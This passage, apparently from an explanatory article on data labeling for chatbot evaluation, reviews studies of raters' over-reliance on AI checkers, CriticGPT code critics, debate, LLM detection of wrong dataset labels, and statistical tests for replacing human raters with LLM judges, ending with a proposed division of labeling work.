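Offering raters a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem of over-reliance. In a further experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their labels were right. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on items it got wrong than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

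### What changed with practice

To get enough labels for a majority vote, DeepMind repeated the quotation experiment with about six ratings per sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters.

But this repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided labels came from the first round, so practice could explain some of the two-point difference. A third round supports this explanation. In that round, individual unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining the checker with the majority vote of these practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy when the raters worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotations, a negligible difference.

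Once raters had practised, showing them the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting AI assistance as raters improve. Their results also suggest that training raters may be as useful as building them an assistant.

All these percentages depend on reference labels that also came from people. Each label is the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but they don't give an error rate. The labels are probably least reliable on the 280 uncertain sentences. Crowd raters and fact-checkers may also have read the same misleading web pages and made the same mistakes.

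Correcting a reference label that the crowd matched and the AI didn't would lower the crowd's score by one sentence and raise the AI's by one. The crowd led by about 30 sentences, so 15 such corrections, or 5% of the 280 sentences, would erase its lead. Correcting errors that favoured the AI would widen the lead instead. Specialists could settle whether the lead is real by rechecking the sentences on which the crowd and the AI disagreed.

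### Critics that point out possible errors

An AI assistant can also criticise an answer and leave the final rating to a person. The best-known example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained to comment on errors in computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study is still useful because it compared people, AI critics and teams of both.

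OpenAI needed code with known errors, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

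Other contractors reviewed the programs without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

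The critics also reported many more bugs that didn't exist. A longer critique is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. To address this, OpenAI generated 28 critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of *r* + *bn*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages criticised and *b* is an adjustable bonus. Raising *b* finds more bugs but also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

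In the team experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's. People often deleted comments and less often added any, which removed imaginary bugs but didn't make the critiques more complete than CriticGPT's.

OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

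The fourfold difference overstates the critic's contribution, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of the "flawless" answers, for instance, those with confirmed problems would make up 12% of the total. Some contractors may also have accepted persuasive but mistaken critiques. OpenAI didn't train a chatbot on the improved labels, so the study can't show whether better labels would produce a better model.

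### Debate for human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, debate helps when the AI has information that the judge lacks. McAleese and colleagues say that many of those experiments used questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. When the judge and the AI had the same information, debate gave little benefit, and extra rounds of argument didn't help.

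The DeepMind raters who saw opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time on the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower with debate than with quotations alone. These raters could search the web themselves, so the AI had no information that was unavailable to them.

It was a weak test of debate, though. Each side made its case only once, the model had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters were given twice as much text as with the next-longest form of help. Debate made no significant difference, whether the checker was right or wrong. This suggests that many raters ignored it. Still, the lack of a difference means that the opposing argument prevented the over-reliance that a single argument caused.

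### Searching for wrong labels

Models can also search existing datasets for labels that look wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* tested this on four datasets in which people had judged whether one text was consistent with another. Four language models labelled 160 items from each dataset, using four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities from all 16 combinations of model and prompt and chose the more likely label. Where this label differed from the original, two of the researchers rechecked the item without seeing either label. They agreed on 76% of these items at first and 93% after discussion.

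| Dataset | Task | Models disputed the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Conversation | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one example, the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent", although the passage names Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The models gave a 98% probability that the sentence was consistent, and the researchers agreed that it was.

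On three of the four datasets, however, the original label was right in most disputes, so replacing every disputed label there would have introduced more errors than it removed. But more than two thirds of the labels that the models disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong. In training data, reversing only the labels disputed with high confidence improved a smaller model by up to 4%, while reversing random labels brought no such gain.

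Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from 76% to 73%, which moved it from second place to eighth out of nine. It had been fine-tuned on other items from the same datasets, so it may have learned the original raters' mistakes.

This search favours the models because nobody rechecked the roughly 458 of 640 labels that the models didn't flag. If 5% of those were wrong, correcting the 23 additional errors could lower a model's accuracy by up to 3.6 points. Rechecking a random sample of the unflagged labels would show how large this effect is.

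### Comparing a judge with the raters

Before an LLM judge replaces a rater, developers usually check whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, had models mark the exact words that were wrong in machine translations and in texts such as weather forecasts, and mark propaganda techniques in news articles. In some cases the models agreed with skilled raters about as well as those raters agreed with each other. But when the researchers reread a sample, 49.5% of the models' annotations were completely correct, or 56.5% for models that reason before answering. The qualified crowd raters did about equally well, so a model could match them and still make many errors.

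Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three raters, who typically label the same 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how well that rater's label matches the others' labels, and how well the judge's label does.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the rater does, and the share on which the rater matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
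3. Subtract a margin from the rater's share to allow for the cost of human work. The suggested margins are 0.1 for crowd raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced share, and repeat for every rater with a correction for running several tests.

The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters, and the margin can decide whether it does. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a rater on 10, the rater does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on a 0.85 share of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 0.90. With the crowd margin of 0.10, the judge needs to exceed 0.80, and its lead of 0.05 is only one standard error, so it doesn't win. With the expert margin of 0.20, it needs to exceed 0.70 and wins easily. The same record is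 therefore good enough to replace an expert but not a crowd rater. The larger margin for experts makes sense as a way to save money, but it lowers the standard for technical questions, where mistakes may do the most harm.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and the results depended heavily on the question. On skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed for colour but struggled with shape. On summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency with the source, which is the question closest to grounding. The researchers attribute some of the odd results on summaries to imbalanced labels. Showing the models four labelled examples helped, and two models then passed on the summaries as a whole.

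### When raters label different items

The test from Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each individual rater, so it doesn't work well if every rater labels only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing groups of labels. It repeatedly draws random items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that this swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the results must rule out a fall in alpha of 0.04 or more. An inconclusive result is a fail, even if alpha is slightly higher with the judge's labels than with human labels alone.

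The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each case raised this to 47%, though some of the rise may be luck because each judge got several chances. All the text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the text datasets about persuasiveness, loneliness and hate speech.

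One image dataset had independent reference labels, and individual raters were right on 94% of its items. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when the human labels are mostly right.

Omar and colleagues warn that when a judge passes the test, this doesn't show that the human labels are useful. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha among the human raters was below 0.1. If alpha is below 0.2, they recommend collecting better labels before testing a judge.

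### Why passing may prove little

These tests reward agreement with people, even when people are wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of labels, the judge that scores best under their method always gives the majority label. Suppose two of three raters wrongly say that the passage supports the claim that *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a Beatle. A judge that repeats their mistake gets a better score than the rater who read the passage correctly.

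The problem is worse when errors are rare and raters miss most of them. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and three raters each catch 20% of the false claims and wrongly flag 1% of the others. A judge that approves everything would match two of the raters at least as well as the third does on more than 99.9% of claims. A judge that caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would do so on only 97%. Both judges would normally pass against crowd raters, but the one that approves everything would rank higher.

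Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for lopsided labels. The rule from Omar and colleagues would also help, because alpha among these three raters would be only about 0.09. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, the LLM judge found far more errors than the first-pass raters did. Those raters had an alpha of only about 0.15, so their labels would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to use the judge.

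A judge may also share mistakes with the chatbot it checks, especially if both come from the same developer. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 false claims, and the judge would make the same mistake on 40 of them. If the judge passes those 40 and catches 80% of the rest, it finds only 48. Testing it on planted errors wouldn't reveal this, because it might well catch 80% of errors invented by people. Raters who share the mistakes won't reveal it either. Omar and colleagues say that bias shared by people and models limits every test that relies on human labels, but when they simulated one form of this bias, their method still rarely passed a worse judge.

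Using several models helps only if their errors differ. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, GPT-4's answers to four versions of a prompt agreed more closely with each other (Fleiss's kappa of 0.71) than the answers of the four models did (0.52). Running one model repeatedly therefore gives a misleading impression of independent support.

The best protection against errors by an AI judge is to test it on the cases that matter, using labels that specialists have settled with evidence. For grounding, these cases should include real errors by the current chatbot, claims that are true but missing from the passage, and false claims stated confidently. The developer should report precision and recall for each kind, because an average over mostly ordinary claims would hide the judge's failures on rare ones.

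Dialogue quality is different because people's reactions are the standard. Agreement with raters is therefore the right measure, as long as the raters are the people whose reactions matter. If the raters belong to groups that may disagree, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the AI judge separately within each group, since it can pass overall while matching only the larger group's ratings.

### Who should label what

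For a large set of chatbot responses, these results suggest the following division of work.

| Work | Who does it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Split responses into claims and find evidence | A language model | The response and search results |
| Label every claim | An LLM judge from a different developer, run several times | The claim and evidence |
| Label claims on which the judge is unsure | Several trained raters | The claim and quotations, without the judge's verdict |
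| Check a random sample of the judge's confident labels | The same raters | The same, mixed in with the unsure claims |
| Settle disagreements | An adjudicator | All labels, reasons and evidence |
| Label the test set | Specialists | The response and sources, with AI criticism only after a first answer |
| Judge dialogue quality | Several people like the intended users | The conversation |

Suppose there are 10,000 claims and the judge performs as DeepMind's did. About 1,500 uncertain claims would go to people, along with perhaps 425 of the 8,500 confident ones. If the judge is wrong on 7.6% of its confident labels, the sample should contain about 32 mistakes and give an estimated error rate of roughly 5% to 10%. The developer can then judge whether the savings justify several hundred wrong labels. If they don't, the developer can raise the confidence threshold and send more claims to people.

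The developer should use one set of specialists' labels to choose the threshold and another to measure the result. Specialists should also check some claims on which the judge and the raters agree, to look for shared mistakes. An LLM judge can take over labeling for some dialogue quality questions once it has passed a replacement test for each one, while people continue to label a random sample.

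The developer needs to repeat these tests when the chatbot or the judge changes, and when the raters have had more practice. Part of each batch should therefore go to raters who work without AI help, so the developer can see whether the help still improves the labels.
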